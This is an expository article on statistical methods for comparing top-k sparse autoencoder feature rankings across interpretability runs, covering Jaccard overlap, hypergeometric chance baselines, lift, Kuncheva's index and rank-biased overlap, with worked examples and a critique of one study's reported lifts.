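# Comparing top-k feature lists across interpretability runs: overlap measures and chance baselines

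## What is compared when two interpretability runs are compared

A top-k feature list is the set of k internal features of a neural network that score highest on some measure of relevance to a task. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, make such lists because a dictionary of features can hold thousands or millions of entries, too many to inspect. A run is one complete pass of a procedure that produces such a ranking, and comparing the lists from two runs is a way to test whether a finding is reproducible. If a new random seed or a fresh sample of text replaces most of the list, an explanation based on those features has little support. Studies usually report the comparison as one overlap figure, but the same figure can mean strong agreement or none, depending on what the features are, how each run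 ranked them and whether both runs chose from the same set of features.

### Sparse autoencoders

At each layer, a language model computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or part of a word). Single coordinates of this vector seldom have a clear meaning, probably because the model represents more concepts than the vector has coordinates. Researchers therefore train a separate network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on these activations. It rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature, or in many papers a latent.

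The encoder gives every feature a score, p = E(x − b) + c, where x is the activation, E is a matrix with one row per feature, and b and c are learned offsets. A selection rule turns the scores p into coefficients z, nearly all of them zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Dz + b, where each column of D is the direction for one feature. A feature fires on a token when its coefficient for that token is above zero. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to bring x̂ close to x.

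Older SAEs keep every positive score and use a training penalty to limit how many features fire. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest scores. With k = 2 and scores of 3.1, 2.2, 2.1 and 0.4, the features at 3.1 and 2.2 fire, and the other two get coefficients of zero. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the rule on image data. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied it to language models and trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations.

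The hard cutoff makes the set of firing features easy to disturb. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each pair on neighbouring layers of a small language model. One of these SAEs fires 16 of its 32,768 features on each token. When Li set a single feature in the earlier layer to zero, the set of features that fired in the next layer changed in 74 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the pair.

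This k is a setting of the network, which applies it at every token. The k in "top-k list" is chosen by the researcher and applied once, after scoring features over a whole dataset. One study can use both. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses SAEs with k = 160 and then compares lists of the 10 or 20 best-scoring features. Overlap scores also exist for both kinds of k, so they are easy to confuse. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures how far the set of features that fire on a token stays the same when noise is added, and gives 0.067 as the chance level for an SAE that fires an eighth of its features. That number is a baseline for the stability of an encoding and can't be used to judge whether a ranking would come out the same twice.

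### How features receive a rank

The simplest ranking scores compare activations. A researcher runs the model on two sets of texts, for example with positive and negative sentiment, averages each feature's activation over each set, and subtracts one average from the other. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, describe this kind of selection as the prevailing practice for steering, in which feature directions are added to a model's activations to change its output in a chosen way. They test four variants: the difference in mean activation, the difference in how often a feature fires, a filter that requires both, and the mutual information between a feature's activation and the model's behaviour. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) standardises each feature's activations before subtracting, to make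 features comparable.

Attribution scores estimate instead how much a feature matters for the output. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", with a metric m equal to the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". A feature's indirect effect is the change in m when one runs the model on the original prompt but forces this feature to the value it takes on the altered prompt. Repeating that for tens of thousands of features would be slow, so they also use a first-order approximation:

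effect ≈ (∂m/∂f) × (f′ − f)

Here f is the feature's activation on the original prompt and f′ is its activation on the altered one. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every feature at once. Marks and colleagues found the estimate accurate except in the earliest parts of the network, where it is too low. To rank the features, average each one's estimates over prompts and sort by absolute value.

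A third kind of score measures how well a short description captures a feature. In *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of SAE tests, one language model writes an explanation of a feature from texts that activate it. A judge model then receives the explanation and 14 new texts (ten random ones, two with the strongest activations and two sampled in proportion to activation) and predicts which of them activate the feature. The score reflects the judge's accuracy. With 14 texts, a plain accuracy can take only 15 values, so a ranking of thousands of features by this accuracy must contain large ties, and the cut at k falls inside one of them.

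Different scores can produce very different lists from the same SAE. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prompted Gemma-2-9B with "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and examined 39 features that an activation-based method had selected for the task. Zeroing the feature at rank 1 barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while zeroing the one at rank 23 raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example after the main analysis, so it shows only that such cases exist. But across four pairs of model and SAE, they also found that sets of features chosen by attribution changed the output more on held-out prompts than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) likewise suggests that many strongly active features have little influence on the output.

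Scores of the same type agree better than scores of different types. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) compares top-100 lists from three activation statistics on one SAE and finds substantial overlap between all pairs. Since all three statistics summarise the same activations, their overlap is little evidence of whether ranking by attribution would produce a similar list. Interpretability scores can also differ from one another. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a feature that scores 0.9 when the judge checks highlighted tokens and 0.43 when it must recognise whole passages.

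### Shared and separate numbering

When both runs rank the features of the same trained SAE, feature 512 has the same encoder row and decoder column in each, so the overlap is the number of feature indices that appear on both lists. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) rank about 32,000 features of one SAE for Qwen3-1.7B by how much more active they are in answers with a philosophical vocabulary than in other answers, and keep the top 50. They then resample the answers 500 times and record how often each feature stays in the top 50.

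van der Ben and colleagues also hold the features fixed. They vary the corpus, the random draw of example texts, the model that writes the explanations and the wording of those explanations. A fresh draw from the same corpus was enough to undo the ranking on three of their four interpretability scores: the top 10 and top 20 overlapped about as much as random lists would, or less. Because the numbering is shared, there is no doubt about where the disagreement comes from. The features were identical and only their scores had moved.

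When each run trains its own SAE, a feature's index no longer identifies the same feature across runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025) explain why in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. If the rows of an SAE's encoder are shuffled and the columns of its decoder are rearranged to match, the SAE computes the same function with the same features, but feature 512 may now be feature 20,077. Two SAEs that start from different random seeds therefore have no reason to order their features the same way, even if they learn identical dictionaries.

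Features from different SAEs must be paired before their top-k lists can be compared, and some may have no partner (Paulo and Belrose found one for only 42 percent of features in one pair of SAEs). When van der Ben and colleagues compare SAE architectures, they avoid the problem by comparing only the distributions of scores, not the overlap of lists. Skipping the pairing step is an easy mistake to miss. Two SAEs of equal width both have a feature 512, so a count of shared feature numbers runs without an error, and the near-random result looks like evidence of instability.

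Features from two checkpoints, the saved states of a model during training, share the same numbering if one SAE is applied to both checkpoints, but not if a new SAE is trained for each. A shared SAE may describe one of the checkpoints less well.

### Five choices behind an overlap figure

The meaning of an overlap figure depends on five choices, even if the study doesn't state them all: the candidate pool, the ranking score, k, the rule for deciding whether two features are the same, and the chance baseline.

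The candidate pool, of size N, contains every feature that could have entered the list. It is often much smaller than the dictionary because some features never fire. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of features were dead in this way when they took no countermeasures, and 7 percent were dead in their largest SAE. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) admits only features that are active at the token positions relevant to the task, and counts them before any ranking. Van der Ben and colleagues sampled 300 features from one SAE and 2,000 from another to get about 250 active ones from each. Lists drawn from a larger pool overlap less by chance, so a researcher who takes N to be 32,768 when only 1,000 features could have made the list will underestimate the expected chance overlap by a factor of more than thirty.

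The score used to rank features determines what a comparison tests. If both runs use the same score on different text, low overlap points to sampling noise or a real difference between the texts. If they use different scores on the same text, low overlap may only mean that the scores measure different things.

Published values of k vary widely. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* uses values from 16 to 256, while Liu and colleagues use values from 100 to 1,500. Marks and colleagues set a threshold on the effect instead, so their lists can differ in length. With either kind of cutoff, which features near it make the list can be close to arbitrary. With k = 100, Liu and colleagues kept the top 50 features and filled the other 50 places at random from ranks 51 to 150. Over 32 repetitions, some of these mixed sets steered the model better than the original top 100.

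The rule of identity determines when an item on one list counts as the same as an item on the other. If the two runs share a numbering, items match when their numbers match. For separately trained SAEs, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) counts two features as a match when the cosine similarity of their decoder directions is at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) list four things one could compare: decoder directions, activation patterns, effects on the output and verbal explanations. They prove that the first two can disagree completely, because two features can have the same decoder direction and never fire together, or have perpendicular directions and always fire in proportion.

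The baseline estimates how much overlap would arise without the agreement being tested. The most common starting point, the uniform null, makes every candidate equally likely to enter each list, independently in each run. Real features, however, are used very unequally. In the TopK SAEs of *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, a minority of features are heavily used and the majority are rarely used. A baseline can account for this. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the firing patterns of features from two kinds of SAE, using random patterns with the same number of firings as a baseline. Rarity alone explained part of the apparent novelty of its features. That comparison is between pairs of features, but the same concern applies to lists. If some features tend to rank high on any text, two lists will share them for reasons unrelated to the task.

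### A running example, and why features cluster

For example, two runs might rank the same N = 1,000 candidate features from one SAE and each keep the top k = 50, or 5% of the candidates. Two entries match if they have the same feature number. The first baseline is the uniform null, and for now the candidates are treated as unrelated items, like numbered balls in an urn.

In feature splitting, a concept that has one feature in a small SAE is spread over several in a larger one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one feature for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". A ranking for "starts with L" could place either or both of them high.

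Chanin and colleagues also describe feature absorption, which they found in every language-model SAE they tested. In one SAE, a feature fires on most words beginning with S but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" fires there instead and carries the "starts with S" information in its own direction. This happens because training rewards sparsity. The word "short" always starts with S, so merging the two lets the SAE reconstruct the activation with one firing feature instead of two. Chanin and colleagues showed in a toy model with four known features that making one feature fire only alongside another was enough to produce absorption. A ranking for "starts with S" may therefore include different word-specific features depending on which words the sample contains.

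Related features need not have similar ranks. Liu and colleagues report that the members of a split group can have very different activation scores while steering the model about equally well, so small changes in the data could plausibly change which member makes the list. Near-duplicates also occur in SAEs for image models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) examines an SAE trained on CLIP, a model that links images and text, and finds about 1,700 features whose firing overlaps by more than half with that of their closest sibling, though most features remain quite distinct.

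The clustered version of the example exaggerates this structure to keep the arithmetic simple. The same 1,000 candidates now form 100 clusters of 10. Members of a cluster are similar enough to replace one another in a ranking or to enter it together. A top-50 list can hold five whole clusters, or one member from each of fifty clusters. Two runs could select the same fifty clusters but pick a different member from each, and so share no features. If clusters enter whole, replacing one cluster with another changes ten of the fifty places.

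## Jaccard overlap and its value under random selection

Two top-50 lists from the same SAE share some number of features, m. Researchers usually divide m by another quantity before reporting it. The choice of divisor affects how high the result looks, how it changes with list length, and its value when the lists overlap only by chance.

### Jaccard, shared fraction and containment

The shared fraction, s = m/k, is the part of one list that also appears on the other. Jaccard overlap divides m by the number of distinct features on the two lists together. For lists of lengths n₁ and n₂,

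J = m / (n₁ + n₂ − m)

and if both have length k, J = m / (2k − m). With equal lengths, either figure can be worked out from the other: J = s / (2 − s) and s = 2J / (1 + J). A Jaccard of 0.5 means that two thirds of each list is shared. In the running example, two runs that agree on 25 of their 50 features have J = 25/75 = 0.33, which a reader could easily take to mean that only a third of the list survived.

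J is coarse when the lists are short. With k = 10, it can take only eleven values, the lowest of which are 0, 0.053 and 0.111, so one more shared feature raises J by at least 0.05.

J cannot reach 1 when the lists differ in length. If one run returns 50 features, another returns 100, and all 50 are among the 100, then J = 50/100 = 0.5, the highest value these lengths allow. Containment divides m by the length of the shorter list, so it equals 1 here. It suits lists cut at a score threshold, whose lengths differ between runs, but long lists can score high on it by chance. For example, a list of 500 features chosen at random from 1,000 candidates contains, on average, half of any other list.

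### The overlap of two random lists

Under the uniform null, every set of k candidates is equally likely to be a run's list, and the two runs choose independently. Fury, Batliwalla and colleagues derive the resulting distribution of m in *Overlapping Probabilities of Top Ranking Gene Lists*, where the items are genes that differ most between patients and healthy people. Fix the first list. There are C(N, k) possible second lists, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A second list with exactly m shared items takes m of the k items on the first list and the other k − m from the N − k items that are not on it. So

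P(m) = C(k, m) × C(N − k, k − m) / C(N, k)

which statisticians call the hypergeometric distribution. Its mean needs no summation. Each of the k features on the first list has probability k/N of being on the second, so the expected number of shared features is k × k/N = k²/N. With lists of different lengths it is n₁n₂/N.

For N = 1,000 and k = 50, two random lists share 2.5 features on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. They share none about 7 percent of the time and six or more about 3 percent of the time. Six shared features (J = 0.064) would therefore be mild evidence against the uniform null, even though 44 of the 50 features on each list would be missing from the other.

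Putting the mean count into the formula for J gives the usual chance value:

J ≈ (k²/N) / (2k − k²/N) = k / (2N − k)

In the example this is 50/1,950, or 0.026. This is the Jaccard at the average count, which is slightly below the average Jaccard. As m rises, the numerator of m/(2k − m) grows and the denominator shrinks, so J rises faster at higher counts. Counts above the mean therefore add more to the average than counts below it take away. Summing over the distribution gives an expected J of 0.0259 instead of 0.0256. With N = 250 and k = 10 the gap is wider, 0.0214 against 0.0204, or about 5 percent.

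The formula k/(2N − k) is exact under a slightly different null, where each candidate enters each list independently with probability p and the list lengths can vary. *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods* (Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues, 2019) uses this kind of null to test whether two species tend to occur at the same sites, assuming that each species occupies each site independently with a fixed probability. Under this null, a candidate on at least one list is on both with probability p²/(2p − p²) = p/(2 − p). This probability is the same for every candidate, so it is also the expected J, and substituting p = k/N gives k/(2N − k). Chung and colleagues found p-values from a hypergeometric method inaccurate for their problem, but the hypergeometric distribution is the right one for top-k lists because the researcher fixes both lengths in advance.

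Baselines that drop the assumption of equally likely candidates replace the distribution of m but leave the definition of J unchanged.

### Lift and chance-corrected indices

Lift divides the observed J by its chance value. Since J cannot exceed 1, lift cannot exceed (2N − k)/k, which is 39 here. Some studies instead divide the shared count by k²/N. That ratio cannot exceed N/k, which is 20 here, so the two versions are not interchangeable. In the running example, a lift of 5 means the lists share only about 11 of their 50 features.

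A second family of measures subtracts the chance value and rescales the remainder. Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Quantify the Stability of Feature Selection*, give the formula for the best known of them, Kuncheva's index:

KI = (mN − k²) / (k(N − k)) = (m − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

The numerator of the second form is the excess over chance, and the denominator is the largest possible excess. The Kuncheva index is 1 for identical lists, 0 for lists that share the number of features expected by chance, and slightly negative for lists that share fewer, reaching −0.05 in the example when they share none. Five shared features give a lift of 2.1 and an index of 0.05, and 25 give a lift of 13 and an index of 0.47.

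Kuncheva's index requires lists of equal length. The measure that Bommert and Rahnenführer (2020), in *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features*, call SMU does not:

SMU = (m − n₁n₂/N) / (√(n₁n₂) − n₁n₂/N)

SMU reduces to Kuncheva's index when n₁ = n₂ = k. The shorter list's length is a tighter upper bound on m than √(n₁n₂), but using it in the denominator would give a list of 50 a score of 1 against any longer list that contained it. With the square root, a list of 50 inside a list of 100 scores (50 − 5)/(70.7 − 5) = 0.68, where 5 is the overlap expected by chance. Bommert and Rahnenführer use SMU as the reference point for measures that also give credit for similar features.

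With more than two runs, both measures are averaged over all pairs. Five runs make ten pairs, but each run appears in four of them, so the ten values provide less information than ten independent comparisons would.

The ceiling on lift matters most when a study compares settings with different pools or list lengths. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) looks for the smallest set of edges, or connections between a language model's components, that can carry a given behaviour. Each search runs with three seeds, so two seeds produce two lists of edges from the same pool, which has 2,041 edges in GPT-2 and 43,993 in Qwen3-4B. On a subject-verb agreement task, the median number of retained edges in GPT-2 is 453. Two identical lists of that length would have a lift of only 8, while two identical lists of 13 edges from the same model would have a lift of 313.

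Lift can rank two results in the opposite order from Jaccard. A Jaccard of 0.53 is 205 times chance if each list selects one in 194 candidates, while a Jaccard of 0.76 is only 45 times chance if each selects one in 30. The second pair of lists agrees more, and Kuncheva's index also ranks it higher, at 0.86 against 0.69. Lift is useful for judging whether an overlap is above chance, but it is a poor measure of how much two runs agree.

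### A test on automated interpretability scores

The study by van der Ben and colleagues is the most detailed use of lift on SAE features so far. It ranks features from two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, by how well a language model can explain them. For each of the two, it uses one SAE to compare rankings and adds two SAEs of other architectures to compare average scores. It scores every explanation in four ways. Simulation is the correlation between a feature's actual activations and those a judge model predicts from the explanation. Detection tests whether the judge can tell texts that activate the feature from random ones, and fuzzing tests whether it can tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones. Purity measures whether the texts with the strongest activations are the ones that express the explained concept.

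Van der Ben and colleagues changed one part of this procedure at a time. They used four corpora (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia and computer code from GitHub), five random draws of ten texts from the 100 that most activate a feature, two models to write the explanations, and three paraphrases of each explanation. The judge model stayed the same throughout. The target pool size was 250 features, but actual sizes varied. About 190 features were active in all four corpora, and the comparison of draws had 239 features for Pythia and 159 for Apertus.

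Their lifts for top-10 lists, averaged over pairs of runs, were:

| Changed between runs | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.68 | 4.34 | 2.81 | 3.85 |
| Corpus | Apertus | 0.97 | 9.22 | 1.65 | 4.57 |
| Random draw | Pythia | 0.82 | 2.09 | 6.19 | 1.68 |
| Random draw | Apertus | 0.97 | 0.99 | 4.52 | 2.22 |
| Explainer model | Pythia | 12.15 | 2.56 | 8.58 | 20.83 |
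| Explainer model | Apertus | 6.07 | 6.07 | 8.60 | 3.82 |
| Paraphrase | Pythia | 28.22 | 42.87 | 9.25 | 42.87 |
| Paraphrase | Apertus | 43.76 | 43.76 | 12.07 | 30.20 |

Rewording an explanation barely changes the top of the ranking, except under fuzzing. The highest possible lift for Pythia's 267 features is 52.4, and two lists that share nine of their ten features would have a lift of 42.87. The paper's main text gives the highest lift on Apertus as 43.87, but the appendix gives 43.76 for Apertus and 42.87 for Pythia, so 43.87 is probably a mistake.

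A new random draw, by contrast, replaces most of the list. On simulation, detection and purity, lift stays between 0.8 and 2.3 at k = 10 and between 0.8 and 1.9 at k = 20. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute the noise to the texts used for scoring. Differences between explanations are not the main cause. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same description (algebraic equations and variable assignments), but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

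#### Do any rankings agree less than chance?

Several lifts are below 1, but the lists are too short to show that overlap is below chance. Van der Ben and colleagues nevertheless describe some of these lifts that way. With N = 250 and k = 10, two random lists share no features 66 percent of the time, one feature 29 percent of the time and two or more about 5 percent of the time. A single pair of lists therefore has a lift of 0, 2.6, 5.4 or more, so a value near 1, such as 0.8, can only be an average over several pairs.

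We can convert the averages back into counts. A lift of 0.82 for simulation on Pythia corresponds to three shared features across all ten pairs of draws, where random lists would share about four. On Apertus, 0.97 corresponds to six shared features, compared with 6.3 expected by chance. The 0.68 for corpora on Pythia corresponds to two shared features across six pairs of corpora, compared with an expected three. None of these shortfalls is unusual under random selection.

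The paper also reports a lift of 0.68 between the Pile and C4 on both models, and uses it to argue that even two similar corpora produce unrelated rankings. In the appendix, however, 0.68 is the Pythia average over all corpora, and the Apertus figure is 0.97. The 0.68 also cannot be the lift for the Pile and C4 alone, because with about 190 features, two top-10 lists have a lift of 0 if they share no features and at least 1.9 if they share any. It therefore gives no separate evidence about similar corpora.

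The results rule out strong agreement. The 95 percent interval for simulation across draws on Pythia runs from 0 to 1.78, on a scale with a maximum near 47. The two lists show no detectable agreement beyond chance, which is enough to undermine any study that picks its ten best features from one draw.

A similar problem affects the study's other reliability measure, the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features. For simulation across draws, the ICC is −0.02 on Pythia and −0.05 on Apertus, and van der Ben and colleagues take the negative values to mean that the rankings are less consistent than chance. But the version of the ICC they use for draws also counts a shift in all the scores as disagreement, even though such a shift doesn't change the rankings. The shifts were large, with average simulation scores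 on Pythia ranging from −0.12 to 0.52 over the five draws. The order of the draws by average score was the same on Apertus.

If each feature's texts had been an independent sample, an average over 239 features should have moved by only about 0.02 between draws. The draws therefore seem to differ in a way that affects all features together. A common random seed may have picked the same positions in every feature's list of 100 texts. That would not change the low top-10 overlap, but it would inflate the share of variance that the study attributes to random draws (50 percent for simulation on Pythia in the appendix, 59 percent in the main text). The study's broader claim that SAE architecture matters less than the scoring procedure depends partly on that share. In the appendix, architecture accounts for at most 15 percent of the variance on any score.

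#### Ties

Coarse scores lead to ties here too. The detection score is based on ten activating and ten random texts, so it moves in steps of 0.05. The example scores for fuzzing move in the same steps, and most of them are 0.50, 0.55 or 0.60. Van der Ben and colleagues do not say how they broke the ties.

The tie-breaking rule can raise or lower the overlap. Suppose the same 40 features tie for the top score in each of two runs. If the researcher breaks ties at random in each run, the expected overlap of the two top-10 lists is 10 × 10/40 = 2.5 features. If a sorting routine puts lower feature numbers first, all ten match. The routine also inflates the overlap when the tied features are unrelated. With two unrelated groups of 40 from a pool of 250, both lists would come mostly from the first 60 or so feature numbers and would share about 1.4 features on average, more than three times the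 chance value of 0.4.

Such a rule might partly explain why fuzzing has the highest lift across draws. Its Pythia lift of 6.19 lies outside its confidence interval, 3.46 to 5.72, and van der Ben and colleagues advise readers to rely on the interval. But some of the agreement is probably real, since fuzzing also has the highest ICC across draws on both models, and the ICC does not depend on how ties are broken. Breaking ties at random many times and averaging the overlap would show how much the rule contributes to the lift.

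#### A fixed threshold for lift

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat their scoring and treat a lift below 2 as a warning that the top-k list is at or near chance. How strict this threshold is depends on k. With N = 250 and k = 10, one shared feature gives a lift of 2.6, so a single pair of random lists passes about a third of the time. At k = 50, a lift of 2 requires 19 shared features, while chance predicts ten with a standard deviation of 2.5, so random lists almost never pass. Averaging over the ten pairs from five draws makes the test stricter at k = 10 but does not remove the difference. The upper tail of the hypergeometric distribution gives a p-value for one pair that accounts for N and k.

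### How far down the ranking to compare

The measured overlap depends on the choice of k. The table below uses the pool of 1,000 candidates. Its last two columns describe two runs that have the same top ten features and rank all the others at random.

| k | Shared by chance (standard deviation) | J by chance | Ceiling on lift | J, agreement on top 10 only | Kuncheva index, same case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
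| 10 | 0.1 (0.3) | 0.005 | 199 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 2.5 (1.5) | 0.026 | 39 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 10 (2.8) | 0.053 | 19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 250 | 62.5 (5.9) | 0.143 | 7 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 250 (7.9) | 0.333 | 3 | 0.34 | 0.01 |

The raw Jaccard falls from 1.00 to 0.10 and then climbs again, although the runs agree only by chance below rank 10. It climbs because longer lists drawn from a finite pool overlap more by chance. Kuncheva's index keeps falling. A researcher who reported only k = 500 would get J = 0.34 and miss the perfect match in the top ten. Reporting only k = 10 would hide the fact that the agreement stops there.

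P-values also depend on k. Fury and colleagues ranked 22,283 gene measurements by how much they differed between patients and healthy people, separately for rheumatoid arthritis, lupus and psoriatic arthritis, and compared the rankings in pairs at every list length. The p-value for the overlap changed dramatically even between lengths of 10 and 500, and kept shrinking until it reached the smallest number their software could report. The excess over chance peaked at 600 to 800 shared genes, at list lengths between 5,000 and 10,000. Two random lists of 5,000 would share about 1,120 genes, so the overlap at that length was less than twice the chance level but still overwhelmingly significant.

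Small departures from chance are easy to detect in long lists. In the pool of 1,000, an overlap of one and a half times the chance count is less than one standard deviation above the mean at k = 50 and four standard deviations above it at k = 200. Fury and colleagues conclude that a p-value for an overlap means little unless it is reported with the rule that set the list length. They also repeated the analysis without the 7,000 genes with the lowest overall activity, most of which were unlikely to rank high. The peak excess fell to between 400 and 600, as expected, since a smaller pool raises the chance overlap, but the pattern was the same.

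Plotting the overlap at several values of k, beside the range expected by chance at each, avoids dependence on one arbitrary cutoff. The points on this curve are not independent, because the top 50 contains the top 10. Testing only the k with the best result would overstate the evidence. A fair test fixes k in advance or compares the curve's highest point with the highest points of many curves from random rankings.

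#### Score separability

A researcher who knows how noisy the scores are can use a single run, rather than a sweep, to estimate where the ranking becomes unreliable. Suppose two features have true scores that differ by a gap g, and each measured score has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The weaker feature then outranks the stronger one with probability Φ(−g / (σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The order is wrong about 2 percent of the time when the gap is 3σ, 24 percent when it is σ, and 47 percent when it is a tenth of σ.

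Each feature's attribution score is an average over prompts, so its noise can be estimated from the same data. The standard error of the difference between two features' scores is the standard deviation of their per-prompt differences, divided by the square root of the number of prompts. The calculation uses per-prompt differences because both features are scored on the same prompts, and a prompt that raises one estimate may raise the other. When features are sorted by absolute value, a feature whose effect is zero on average but varies widely between prompts can reach the list because of noise alone.

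J depends on how many candidates lie close enough to the cutoff for noise to move them across it. If 35 features in the running example are clearly above the cutoff at rank 50 and another 30 are indistinguishable from one another, each run fills its last 15 places from those 30 at random. Two runs then share 35 features plus an average of 15 × 15/30 = 7.5, for a J of about 0.74. If only 10 features are clearly above the cutoff and the other 40 places are filled at random from 100 candidates, the expected overlap is 26 features and J is about 0.35. The two runs in each case have the same true scores, so a J of 0.35 in the second case would be no reason to think that anything but the noise had changed. Moving the cutoff up to rank 10 in that case would restore almost complete agreement.

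When scores fall off smoothly, with no clear group at the top, the correlation between two runs' scores roughly predicts the overlap. For detection on Pythia, the ICC across random draws is 0.18, and the average score hardly changes between draws, so the correlation should also be about 0.18. If the scores were normally distributed, two top-10 lists from 250 features would then share 0.8 features on average, for a lift of about 2.2. Van der Ben and colleagues measured a lift of 2.09. For such lists to share half their features, the correlation would have to be about 0.8.

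## Rank-biased overlap and its value under random ranking

Jaccard overlap ignores the order of a list and depends on where the researcher cuts the ranking. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) compares two rankings at every depth and averages the results, giving the most weight to the top. Webber, Moffat and Zobel designed it for search engine results, which are often incomplete and share only some items (*A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, 2010). RBO has a parameter, p, in place of the cutoff k, and its value for random rankings depends heavily on p and on the number of candidates.

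### Agreement at each depth

The agreement at depth d, written A_d, is the number of features that appear among the first d in both rankings, divided by d. RBO is a weighted average of these agreements:

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × A_d

The sum runs over all depths d = 1, 2, 3, …, and p lies between 0 and 1. Webber and colleagues base the weights on a model of a reader who starts at the top of both lists and, after each rank, continues with probability p or stops with probability 1 − p. The probability of stopping at depth d is (1 − p)p^(d−1), so RBO is the expected agreement at the depth where the reader stops. The average stopping depth is 1/(1 − p), which is 10 for p = 0.9.

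For example, one run ranks five features A, B, C, D, E and another ranks the same five C, A, B, E, D. Their Jaccard overlap is 1. At p = 0.9, the terms of the RBO sum are:

| Depth | Run 1 | Run 2 | Shared so far | Agreement | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 2 | B | A | 1 | 0.50 | 0.090 | 0.045 |
| 3 | C | B | 3 | 1.00 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 4 | D | E | 3 | 0.75 | 0.073 | 0.055 |
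| 5 | E | D | 5 | 1.00 | 0.066 | 0.066 |

The products add up to 0.246. The weights add up to 0.41, because the other 0.59 belongs to depths below the fifth rank. If agreement stays at 1 from there on, those depths add 0.59 and the RBO is 0.84.

Because so much weight falls below the fifth rank, reversing the five features (E, D, C, B, A) lowers the score only to 0.74. At p = 0.5, where depths below the fifth rank carry 3 percent of the weight, the same reversal gives a score of 0.15.

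### What p controls

RBO can also be written as a sum over shared features. Suppose one run ranks a feature third and the other ranks it eighth. It counts towards the agreement at depth 8 and at every greater depth, so its contribution depends only on the worse of its two ranks. If that rank is r, the contribution is

w(r) = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1)/d, summed over all d ≥ r

At p = 0.9, a feature that both runs rank first contributes 0.256. The contribution falls to 0.156 if the worse of its two ranks is 2, to 0.066 if it is 5, and to 0.024 if it is 10.

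Adding these contributions over the first ten ranks gives 0.86, so the top ten features determine 86 percent of the score at p = 0.9. The weights on the first ten depths add up to only 0.65. The first figure is higher because the top ten features also count at greater depths. At depth 20, for instance, they make up half of the features compared.

Researchers who want to avoid an arbitrary k still have to choose p. Suppose again that two runs agree on their top ten features and rank the other 990 at random. If they also put the ten in the same order, their RBO is 0.86 at p = 0.9 and 0.46 at p = 0.98, where the reader goes 50 ranks deep on average.

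Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker (2020), in *Assessing top-k preferences*, offer a rough conversion between p and k. They used RBO to score search systems against an ideal ranking, and tuned p by hand until the systems came out in much the same order as under NDCG, a standard measure of search quality that uses only the first k results. They settled on p = 0.80 for k = 3, 0.85 for k = 5, 0.90 for k = 10 and 0.95 for k = 20. These values come from web search and may not suit feature rankings, but they show the range of depths that common choices of p cover.

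### Three scores for the same short lists

RBO is an infinite sum, so a researcher who has only the top k of each ranking must decide what to assume about the rest. Papers use the name RBO for values computed under at least three different assumptions.

The simplest way to compute rank-biased overlap from top-k lists is to stop the sum at depth k. Two identical lists then score 1 − p^k, or 0.41 for five features at p = 0.9. This treats agreement as zero from depth 6 onwards, which is impossible because the five shared features make agreement at depth 6 at least 5/6.

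Webber and colleagues' lower bound keeps counting the features already shared and assumes that no new ones match. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, write out the amount this adds to the truncated sum when the lists share m features:

m × ((1 − p)/p) × [ln(1/(1 − p)) − Σ p^d/d], summed over d from 1 to k

For five identical features at p = 0.9, this is 0.26, which brings the score to 0.67. The upper bound assumes that the unseen features match as early as they can. With a longer list, the lower bound can only rise and the upper bound can only fall.

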